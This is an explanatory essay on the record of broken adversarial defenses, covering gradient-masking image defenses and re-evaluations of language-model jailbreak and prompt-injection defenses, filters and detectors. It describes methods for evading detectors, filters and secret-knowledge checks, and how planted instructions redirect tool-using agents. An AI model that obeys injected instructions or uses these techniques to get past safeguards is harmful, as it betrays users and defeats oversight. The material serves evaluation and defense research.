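# What the record of broken adversarial defenses shows about the tractability of robust machine learning

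## What does it mean to defend a model against adversarial inputs, and to break the defense?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Researchers first studied such inputs in spam filters and image classifiers, and have since turned to language models, the systems behind chatbots. A defense is a change to a model, its training or its surroundings that is intended to make hostile inputs fail. A break is a demonstration that a defense fails under the conditions in which its designer claimed it would hold. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues write in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that hundreds of defenses have been proposed, but only a handful have held up as claimed. People disagree about what this record shows, and much of the disagreement comes from definitions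 that are easy to confuse.

### A cat with the wrong label

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, each photograph 32 pixels by 32. A classifier receives a photograph of a cat as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. It computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. An attacker may raise or lower every number by up to a small limit, written ε (epsilon). With ε = 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. If some combination of these changes turns the output from "cat" to "dog", the altered photograph, which a person would still recognise as a cat, is an adversarial example.

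In symbols, let x be the original photograph, y its correct label, δ (delta) the list of changes and f(x)_c the score for class c. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended classifiers, count an attack as successful when

arg max_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y, with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i.

Random noise seldom does this, even when it is much larger than δ. The attacker has to choose the direction of each change, which takes little computation in an ordinary neural network. The network's loss rises as the correct label becomes less probable, and the gradient of the loss shows whether a small increase in each of the 3,072 values would raise or lower it. The fast gradient sign method of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) takes a single step, moving every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Stronger attacks take many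 small steps, recompute the gradient after each one and bring any value that has passed the limit back within it. The best known of these is projected gradient descent.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, ran the one-step method on 50,000 images against a standard classifier. Even at the smallest values of ε they tried, starting at 2/255, the method halved the classifier's accuracy. In later experiments they kept ε at or below 16/255, reasoning that people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. They also printed an altered photograph of a washing machine and viewed it through a phone's camera. The phone's classifier mislabelled it, although they had made the alteration without any access to that classifier.

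### The rules of the contest

A threat model determines whether a change counts as a success by specifying what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. In the cat example, the attacker wants any wrong label and may change each value by up to 8. In a white-box setting, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be a full set of scores or just the final answer.

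In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise designers to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. They take the rule from cryptography, where the method is public and only the key is secret. A defender may likewise keep a secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, as long as it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

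An attack must also stay within the threat model to count as breaking the defense. Suppose a designer claims that a classifier withstands changes whose total size, measured as straight-line distance, is at most 1.5. Someone who fools it with changes that satisfy a different limit has learned something useful about the classifier, Carlini and colleagues write, but has not broken the defense, since the designer never claimed to stop such changes. A break in this strict sense therefore refutes a claim the designer made. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) followed this rule in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacking each defense within its stated limits.

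### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, ideally under every change the threat model permits. Nobody can try every change, and Croce and colleagues note that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard (impractically slow in the worst case) even for networks with a single layer. So evaluators run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly.

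An invented case shows what such a count is worth. A classifier labels 900 of 1,000 untouched photographs correctly. An attack finds adversarial versions of 300 of them, which leaves 600, and the designer reports a robust accuracy of 60%. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, is 300 out of 900, or 33%. A year later someone else tries a better attack, which defeats a further 250. Robust accuracy is now 35%, although the classifier is the same as before. A third attack may lower the figure again, but none can raise it, since a photograph that one attacker has turned into an adversarial example stays vulnerable however many others fail on it. For any attack A, therefore,

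true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy measured with A.

How far below, the measurement cannot reveal. A floor has to come from a mathematical proof, which is what a certified defense supplies.

The robust accuracy that a paper reports for its defense is often much too high. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers with a package of four attacks that needs no tuning. In all but one case, a version of the package that uses slightly more computation gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. Even the standard version lowered the figure by more than 10% for 13 models.

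Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to find only one way through a defense, while a defender has to show that there is none. A failed attack is therefore equally consistent with a robust model and a weak attack. Zimmermann and colleagues compare evaluating a defense to proving an impossibility theorem, where a flawed argument is far easier to write than a sound one. Ordinary testing does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. An evaluator who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for the failing input and needs to find it only once.

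For the same reason, a static test, which reuses attacks made before the defense existed, is weak evidence. The inventors of those attacks tuned them to older models. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes the familiar attacks as a stand-in for the true worst case, and a designer who adjusts a defense until those attacks fail may have improved only its performance against the stand-in. Some defenses do this through obfuscated gradients, spoiling the gradient an attacker would follow without removing the adversarial examples. An adaptive attack, by contrast, is designed with knowledge of the particular defense.

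In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compared static and adaptive attacks on two defenses for language models that use software tools. Spotlighting marks untrusted material, such as a retrieved document, so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any such material. Against the fixed attacks of a standard benchmark, attack success rates were as low as 1%. The rate rose above 95% for both defenses when the researchers used an automated search, in which a language model proposed variations on earlier attacks and the more successful ones were kept. Failing the benchmark would have shown that these defenses did not work, but passing it was almost no evidence that they could withstand an attacker who adapts.

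### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In attacks on language models, the user can be the attacker or the victim. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for making explosives. In a prompt injection, somebody else hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an e-mail or a web page. These instructions make the model act against the user's intent, for example by deleting the user's files or sending private ones to a stranger.

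Neither attack has a small ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change the input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why attacks on images need this limit. The correct label depends on the picture, so an attacker who replaces a cat photo with a dog photo changes the correct label instead of fooling the classifier. Limiting the pixel changes keeps the correct label fixed. A language model should not give instructions for making explosives whatever the prompt, so a jailbreaker may write anything, including a role-play, a very long prompt or a string of gibberish.

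Jailbreaks also lack an exact criterion of success. Anyone can check whether an image's label changed, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and evaluators commonly ask another language model to judge. Rando and colleagues report that many such judges count any answer that is not a refusal, even a harmless one. For images, the measured attack success rate can be too low, because a better attack might have succeeded more often, but not too high. For jailbreaks, it can also be too high, because a judge may count harmless answers as successes. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason. Success is easier to verify for prompt injection, because an evaluator can often check directly whether, for example, an unauthorised e-mail was sent.

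Attacks on language models are also harder to search for. Text is made of separate words and fragments, so an attacker cannot change it by a tiny amount as they can a pixel, and gradients are a poor guide. A simple algorithm beats any human attacker on images, but as of 2025 experts still regularly found attacks on language models that the algorithms missed, and Nasr and colleagues added a competition with more than 500 participants to their automated methods. A convincing test of a language-model defense therefore tends to need skilled people as well as computing time.

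Some researchers think jailbreaks are easier to defend against than adversarial images, because the developer only has to suppress certain outputs on every input, while an image classifier has to label every picture correctly. Rando and colleagues are not convinced, because an attacker can split a forbidden request into questions that each look innocent.

### What "intractable" might mean

When Croce and colleagues call exact robust accuracy intractable, they mean that the computation takes too long. Funders use the word differently. For them tractability is how much of a problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve:

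tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the world spends $50 million a year on robustness, and a 100% increase would solve 10% of the problem. Tractability would then be 0.10 ÷ 1.00 = 0.1. If another field could solve 4% of its problem with 10% more money, its tractability would be 0.4, four times as high.

The share of the problem that a defense has solved is hard to define because it depends on what counts as the problem. Suppose a classifier has 90% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 50% under attack. If the problem is the 40-point gap, a defense that raises accuracy under attack to 54% has solved a tenth of it. A funder who wants a system that no determined attacker can fool even once would say the same defense has solved none of it.

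Someone who calls robustness intractable may have any of three claims in mind:

- **Robustness is impossible.** No defense makes a lasting difference to an attacker who adapts. One defense that kept a useful level of protection through years of competent attack would refute this.
- **Perfect robustness is impossible.** Any useful model will have some input that fools it. This is compatible with a great deal of progress: manufacturers rate safes by the minutes they resist tools, and nobody concludes that safes are useless.
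- **Extra money buys little robustness.** This is a claim about a rate, and it is the only one of the three that is about tractability in the funders' sense.

If robustness were impossible, the other two claims would follow. But a proof that perfect robustness is impossible would not settle what return the money spent on robustness brings. That return could also be poor even if the problem is solvable, for example because researchers keep spending the money on methods that do not work, without noticing.

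One of two competing readings of the record is that robustness is intractable. Researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples by the time Croce and colleagues described their ranking, yet attackers still defeat most of the defenses that experts re-examine. These include defenses against small pixel changes, which Rando and colleagues class as a "toy" problem. If this reading is right, we should expect the next defenses to fail too, and more money to change little.

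On the other reading, designers tested their defenses badly. They ran weak or static attacks, mistook the failure of those attacks for robustness, and published defenses that competent testing would have broken. The breaks are then evidence of how poorly the field evaluated its work, and don't show how hard robustness is to achieve.

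## What happened to the published defenses for image classifiers?

By 2017, researchers had made little progress in getting image classifiers to label adversarial examples correctly, and several had turned to detecting them instead. A system that detects an adversarial input can reject it without working out what the picture shows. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked all ten detection methods from the first seven papers that proposed them. Further re-evaluations followed in 2018 and 2020, and the three rounds make up much of the record for image classifiers.

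### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They measured distance rather than robust accuracy. Distance here means how much their attack had to change an image before the classifier mislabeled it and the detector let it pass. A useful detector should force the attacker to make changes that a person would notice.

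Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against attackers who did not know a detector existed. Some of the original tests relied on weak attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. One detector, which examines the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the adversarial photographs made with simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary photographs.

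An attacker who knew the detector could defeat all ten. The usual method was to merge the classifier and the detector into one function and attack that. Suppose the classifier computes a score Z(x)_i for each of ten classes, and a second network computes D(x), which is positive for suspicious inputs. Carlini and Wagner added an eleventh class, "adversarial", with the score

G(x)_11 = (D(x) + 1) · max_j Z(x)_j,

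and left the other ten scores as they were. As long as the highest ordinary score is positive, the eleventh score exceeds it when D(x) is positive and falls below it when D(x) is negative. Any image that G assigns to a wrong ordinary class has therefore fooled both networks, and an existing attack can search for one without modification. On MNIST this worked every time. The average distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

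An attacker did not need full knowledge of the defense to break it. Carlini and Wagner split the training data for a similar detector in half, trained the defender's version on one half and a copy on the other, and attacked the copy. Of the resulting images, 98% also fooled the defender's version.

One detector relied on a real difference between adversarial and natural MNIST digits in certain statistical components of the image. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border, a feature of the dataset rather than of adversarial examples as such. MNIST digits sit in the middle of an empty frame, so the outermost pixels are almost always zero, and ordinary attacks had changed them slightly. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving those components unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such frame.

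The detector that held up best runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off each time, and rejects an image if the outputs disagree. The first attack on it failed because the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner then searched for images that would fool many of these randomly altered classifiers at once, and 98% of them evaded the detector. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times as large as before, but they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten detectors that was "not completely broken", and thought randomisation was the most promising direction for future work.

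Most of the other nine gave little or no protection, even on the simple digits. The exact figures warrant caution because Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors, whose designers had not released their code.

### Nine defenses from one conference

Designers began to test against stronger attacks that take many gradient steps, and by 2018 many reported that their defenses withstood even these. To explain why, Athalye and colleagues examined all nine papers accepted to ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defenses depended on obfuscated gradients, and the team's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Because the team did not pick out defenses that looked weak, these results give a failure rate for one conference in one year.

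Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which a defense can obfuscate its gradients, and developed a remedy for each.

Shattered gradients arise when a step in the defense has no derivative, or a misleading one. Thermometer encoding, for example, writes each colour value as a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 and 0.69, on a scale from 0 to 1, both become 1111110000. Most tiny changes therefore have no effect, and the attacker has no gradient to follow.

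The remedy is easiest to see with a preprocessor g, which cleans up an image before the classifier f labels it. The defended classifier is f(g(x)), and by the chain rule its gradient is the derivative of g multiplied by the gradient of f at the cleaned image. If g rounds the colour values, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and so is the product. But a preprocessor should leave the picture looking much the same, so that g(x) ≈ x, and the function that leaves x exactly the same has a derivative of 1. Putting 1 in place of the useless derivative gives, at any image x̂,

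∇ₓ f(g(x)) |_{x = x̂} ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) |_{x = g(x̂)}.

The attacker runs the image through the preprocessor, computes the gradient of the ordinary classifier at the preprocessed image, and uses that gradient to change the original image.

Suppose g rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 32. Values of 110 and 111 both become 96, so the true gradient is zero. The attacker instead computes the gradient of f at 96 and finds, say, that a higher value would raise the loss. The attacker then raises the original value one step at a time from 110 to 113. This change of 3 is well within a limit of 8, but at 113 the rounded value jumps to 128. Rounding has therefore enlarged the change that reaches the classifier to 32, four times the limit.

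The general method, which Athalye and colleagues named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, runs the image through the real defense but computes the gradient with a smooth stand-in for any step that lacks a useful one. When they used the stand-in in both directions, the attack became much weaker or failed. For thermometer encoding, a ramp replaced each sudden switch from 0 to 1. The designers had reported 50% robust accuracy for the encoding on its own, and the new attack reduced it to 0%.

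Stochastic gradients come from randomness. One defense resizes each image to a random size and pads it with a random border before classifying it. A gradient computed for one size and border can be wrong for the next, so the attacker should aim for an image that works on average. If t is a random transformation, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from k random draws:

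∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)).

The paper that proposed the resizing defense reported 32.8% accuracy against an attack that used a small fixed set of sizes and borders, and dismissed a search over many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over random draws and reduced accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. For another defense, which randomly switches off parts of the network, ten draws per step gave a useful gradient. Both of these broken defenses used randomization, the direction that had looked most promising in 2017.

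Gradients vanish or explode when a defense runs a long loop before classifying. Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. It searches for the z whose picture best matches the input, then classifies that picture. An attacker who differentiates through the search multiplies together one factor per step. A hundred factors of 0.5 give about 10⁻³⁰ and a hundred factors of 2 give about 10³⁰. Gradients that small or large don't help the attacker choose a direction.

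The remedy is a change of variable. The attacker writes x = h(z), choosing h so that the loop leaves its outputs unchanged, g(h(z)) = h(z). Then

f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)),

and the loop drops out of the calculation. For Defense-GAN, h is the generator itself: the attacker looks for a z whose picture is close to the original digit but gets the wrong label. Athalye and colleagues found such a picture every time, at 1.46 times the distance that an undefended classifier required. This defeats only an idealised Defense-GAN, however, in which the search always finds the best match. The real search is imperfect. It moves the pictures slightly, and that was enough to spoil the attack. Athalye and colleagues fell back on a smooth stand-in, which left the real defense with 55% accuracy. This was the partial break. They also used a stand-in against PixelDefend, a defense built on the same idea, and cut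 its accuracy from the 46% its designers had reported to 9%. The change of variable did not by itself break any of the seven defenses in the form their designers had published.

The table gives the accuracy left after the attacks. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.031 on the change to each value is about 8 steps out of 255. ImageNet has much larger photographs and many more classes than CIFAR-10, and is harder to classify.

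| Defense | Gradient problem | Images | Limit on the change | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 root-mean-square | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | 0% |
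| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 per value | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 root-mean-square | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 per value | 15% |

The designers of local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an image's neighbours are spread around it, did not intend it as a defense, but they had reported that it could tell adversarial examples from natural images and that their own attempt to evade it had failed. Athalye and colleagues evaded a detector based on it without designing their attack around the measure. They made adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, and the detector passed 97% of them as harmless, compared with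 98% of untouched images.

The two defenses at the bottom of the table both train on adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed accuracy of either. Adding PixelDefend to adversarial training did not improve accuracy under attack, and adding thermometer encoding lowered it. The thermometer encoding paper had reported 80% for the combination, but accuracy fell to 30% under the new attack, less than adversarial training achieves alone. This happened because the combined model had been trained against a weak attack, which left it vulnerable to a stronger one.

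### Thirteen more

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and found attacks that lowered the performance of all thirteen below what had been claimed. By then, nearly all designers had tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017.

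Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that covered different ideas, and where they expected two to fail in the same way, they kept only one. This makes it hard to blame the thirteen failures on a single popular idea. It also means that thirteen out of thirteen isn't a failure rate for the whole field, whereas the 2018 count was a failure rate for one conference. Tramèr and colleagues reported every defense they had initially selected, and the designers of twelve of the thirteen confirmed that the attacks worked.

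Most of the designers had seriously tried and failed to break their own defenses, which outsiders then broke. The exact number is slightly uncertain. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) gives it as ten, while the full study describes four defenses for which it found no clear adaptive test.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to spoil gradients. It keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are the largest, which makes the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found a series of small plateaus, with jumps between them even when the image changed by less than 0.1%. The gradient describes only the plateau the image is on, so they estimated the overall slope from 20,000 random small changes at each step and followed it for 100 steps. Accuracy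 on CIFAR-10 fell from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. The version they attacked also used adversarial training, so k-Winners-Take-All had removed almost all the protection that adversarial training would have given by itself.

Another defense borrows from error-correcting codes, which recover a message even when some of its bits are wrong. Its designers repeatedly split the ten classes into two random groups and trained one classifier per split to decide which group an image belongs to. The system then picks the class that best fits all the outputs. The designers reported 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code passed the outputs through a series of exponentials and logarithms, some of which cancel mathematically but make the gradient numerically unstable. They brought accuracy below 20% by removing the unnecessary steps and using a different loss, then below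 5% by targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts for each.

Researchers had also returned to detecting adversarial examples. One method adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the classifier's scores shift too much, on the theory that adversarial examples are fragile. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce images that are either unusually fragile or unusually confident, and that the method was detecting these side effects. They altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class, and the simpler version of the detector then caught 17%. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none.

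Some breaks needed no insight into the defense. One team had trained several networks to disagree with one another, hoping that no single change to an image would fool them all, and reported 48% accuracy against very small changes. Tripling the step size of a standard attack reduced this to 26%, running 250 steps instead of 10 then reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which did not exist when the team published, reduced it to zero.

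The defenses counted as broken failed to different degrees. For a defense that blends each input with other random images, accuracy under attack fell from 57% to 43.9%, about what the same model achieves with adversarial training alone (42.5%). For a defense that discards random pixels and reconstructs the picture, it fell to 15%. Tramèr and colleagues could not lower it further even after removing the reconstruction step, which suggests that the underlying model had some robustness. They say that some of these techniques may have merit in another form.

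The 2020 study used known attack techniques, whereas the 2018 study had needed new ones. Carlini found the defenses "failing in just the same way as before", although he had expected them to have improved or at least to fail in new ways. They failed mostly because they made gradients hard to follow, which their designers had argued at length they did not do.

### One procedure for every classifier

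The thirteen breaks had taken four researchers two months. Croce and Hein tried to automate the work with AutoAttack, their package of four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust the step size automatically. They begin with large steps and check at intervals whether at least three-quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss. If not, they halve the step size and start again from the best point so far. A third attack looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted label. The fourth searches at random without using gradients, so it can succeed even when a defense has made gradients useless.

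The two gradient-descent attacks differ in the loss they try to raise. The usual loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y. If z_i is the score for class i, the gradient of this loss is

−(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i.

When the classifier is almost certain, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so the whole expression vanishes. A designer can cause this by accident. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes none of the classifier's decisions, but it drives p_y to 1 and stalls the attack. Croce and Hein therefore gave the second version a loss in which any such multiplier cancels:

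−(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. The choice can matter enormously. For one CIFAR-10 model, the attack with the usual loss left an accuracy of 79.67%, hardly below the 81.30% on untouched images. A version with the new loss left 41.16%.

The results were less uniform than those of the hand-made attacks. Of the 49 classifiers without a random component, 13 fell more than 10 points below their published accuracy. Eight of those fell by more than 30 points, including an MNIST classifier that went from 64.25% to zero. For the other 36, the published figure was at most about 10 points too high, and often only two or three. Most of these defenses therefore had a real effect, though their designers had overstated it. The most robust models all used some variation of adversarial training. Defenses with a random component did worse,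 and their accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven of nine tests.

Croce and Hein could test only the models they could obtain, and several designers did not reply or could not supply one. The survey is large, but it is not a random sample of published defenses.

AutoAttack is also sometimes weaker than an attack designed by an expert. It left a k-Winners-Take-All model with 18.5% accuracy, where the attack by Tramèr and colleagues left 0.16%. Most of AutoAttack's success against this model came from its random search, as expected against a defense that makes gradients less useful. Tramèr and colleagues report that AutoAttack was tested on four of the thirteen defenses they studied and only partly succeeded against two that they had broken completely. It also cannot be applied directly to detectors. They argue informally that no automatic test will be enough, because for any given attack,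 someone can build a defense that stops it but is still not robust. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defenses.

### An episode from 2024

A more recent example is *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), which proposes a classifier that works on several versions of each image at once. The classifier shrinks the image to several lower resolutions, adds random noise to each copy, enlarges the copies to the original size and adds noise again. The published code also shifts the colours and contrast at random. The network then makes predictions from several of its intermediate layers as well as from the last. It combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which should be harder for an attacker to manipulate than a plain average.

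The defense did well under AutoAttack, but an independent re-evaluation, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), found that it masked gradients, so the good result was not a reliable sign of robustness. Attackers were already familiar with its main ingredients. They had learned to average over random transformations of the input in 2018, and in 2020 they had defeated several defenses that combined many predictions into one.

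## What happened to the published defenses for language models?

Most designers of language-model defenses have tested them against fixed lists of known attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice for image classifiers a decade earlier. Since 2024, outsiders have re-tested many of these defenses with human attackers and automated searches.

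### Jailbreaking by conversation

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers from Scale AI attack four jailbreak defenses, all built on the same small Llama 3 model. Two of them, RR and its commercial relative CYGNET, use circuit breakers, a method that trains a model to divert the internal activity behind a harmful answer before the answer appears. LAT trains a model while an adversary disturbs its internal activity, and DERTA trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer.

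Earlier tests of such defenses had mostly used automated attacks that send a single message. The Scale AI testers could hold a conversation, as chatbot users can, but could not see inside the model. They tried 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and each tester had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first tester only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch. An attack counted as a success only if a human reviewer and a separate language model both accepted it.

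| Defense | Six automated attacks combined | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (designers' own tests) | 70.4% |

Li and colleagues summarise this as a success rate of over 70% against defenses that had reported single-digit rates. The summary fits LAT and CYGNET well, but people succeeded only about half the time against RR, and DERTA had already failed against the automated attacks. A successful jailbreak took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defense, and about 92% of the successes needed more than one message.

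These results may not be breaks in the strict sense. The designers had measured resistance to single messages, and Li and colleagues object that this threat model is too narrow, without showing that the measurements were wrong. But chatbot users can send more than one message, so the results matter in practice even where they refute no stated claim. The comparison between human and automated attacks is also uneven, because human testing costs orders of magnitude more, and some of the automated attacks had access to the model's internals, while the human testers did not.

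The testers had more trouble with RMU, a method that tries to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. They had no technical training in biosecurity and spent 240 hours in total on 43 questions. Their success rate was still 25.6 percentage points above that of the six automated attacks combined.

Some of the protection also made the models less useful to ordinary users. One tester reported that a model defended with circuit breakers could produce gibberish when asked what doctors do, because the answer would mention disease.

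### Twelve defenses in four families

Nasr and colleagues published the broadest re-evaluation in October 2025. They chose twelve defenses covering a wide range of techniques and picked the kind of attack they thought most likely to work against each. For eight of the twelve they used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where a model uses software tools to handle e-mail, calendars and travel, and some of the material it reads contains planted instructions. They ran their search on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

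The table compares earlier figures with the results of adaptive attacks. Any claim in the table is the designers' own, as reported by Nasr and colleagues, Li and colleagues, or Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Nasr and colleagues measured the other earlier figures themselves, using one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The rows with those measurements use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model unless the table names another.

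| Defense | Family | Earlier figure | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28%, or 1% on MetaSecAlign (fixed attack) | 99% on both |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% (fixed attack) | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | Nearly 0% (claim) | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Nearly 0% (claim) | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Nearly 0% (claim) | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% (claim) | 96% |
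| Protect AI | Filter | 15% (fixed attack) | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% (fixed attack) | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% (fixed attack) | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% (fixed attack) | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Almost no attacks missed (claim) | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% (fixed attack) | 89% |

**Prompting defenses** leave the model unchanged and alter the text around the request. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are meant to keep the model following the user's request. With no defense, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the planted instructions in 30% of cases under the fixed attack and 100% under the search, so Spotlighting did almost nothing for this model even against the fixed attack. The 1% rate came from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, whose rate was already 5% without Spotlighting.

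To defend against jailbreaks, RPO uses an automated procedure to tune a prompt on a collection of existing attacks so that the model refuses harmful requests. A prompt tuned this way can block those attacks without stopping new ones. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that work against models with prompting defenses and the kinds that work against models without them.

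**Training on known attacks.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign generated hostile inputs and trained models to resist them. StruQ and MetaSecAlign are meant to stop a model from obeying instructions embedded in data. StruQ tested whether an attacker could make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. Nasr and colleagues used the same test, and their attack succeeded every time.

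The designers had assumed that models trained to resist some attacks would also resist others. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early adversarial training for image classifiers, which failed when the training attacks were weak or computed in advance. The version that held up in 2018 computes new attacks against the model throughout training, which none of the three language-model defenses did.

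A filter is a separate model that reads the input or output and blocks whatever looks hostile. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks, while Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the injections that got through looked like routine office instructions. A filter strict enough to stop them would also block much legitimate text. Combining several filters did not prevent the attacks either. As with the image detectors of 2017, an attacker could fool both the model and its filter.

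PIGuard has the lowest figure in the table, but it cut the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. With PromptGuard the model still completed 72%, but the filter barely hindered the attacker. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the stricter filters would keep their small advantage if they were tuned to raise an acceptable number of false alarms. They still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

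A filter can also score perfectly on one benchmark and poorly on another, even without an adaptive attack. The detector Attention Tracker separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks. In a re-test cited by Narisetty and colleagues, it missed 69% of attacks on a different benchmark, and a simple adaptive attack raised the miss rate to 100%.

**Secret knowledge.** The last two defenses rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspicious text. If the model fails to repeat it, the text has presumably overridden the model's instructions, and the system rejects it. Its designers tested it against their own adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost none. Nasr and colleagues bypassed it every time and redirected the main model to a different task, which it performed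 with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model would have. The detector catches text that makes a model abandon its instructions, but it can miss text that makes the model reinterpret them.

MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If both runs try to take the same action, such as sending an e-mail, the action must have come from the material the model read. With Llama 3.3 as the underlying model, the search reached a 76% success rate without any information about the defense, and 95% once the attacker knew MELON's published design. The defense relied on attackers not knowing the neutral request, which breaks the rule that a designer should assume an informed attacker.

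### Five hundred human attackers

Alongside their automated attacks, Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges covering ten models and five defenses. Participants wrote text that the model would encounter while working and could see how it responded, but they did not know whether a defense was present. Every challenge was beaten by at least one participant.

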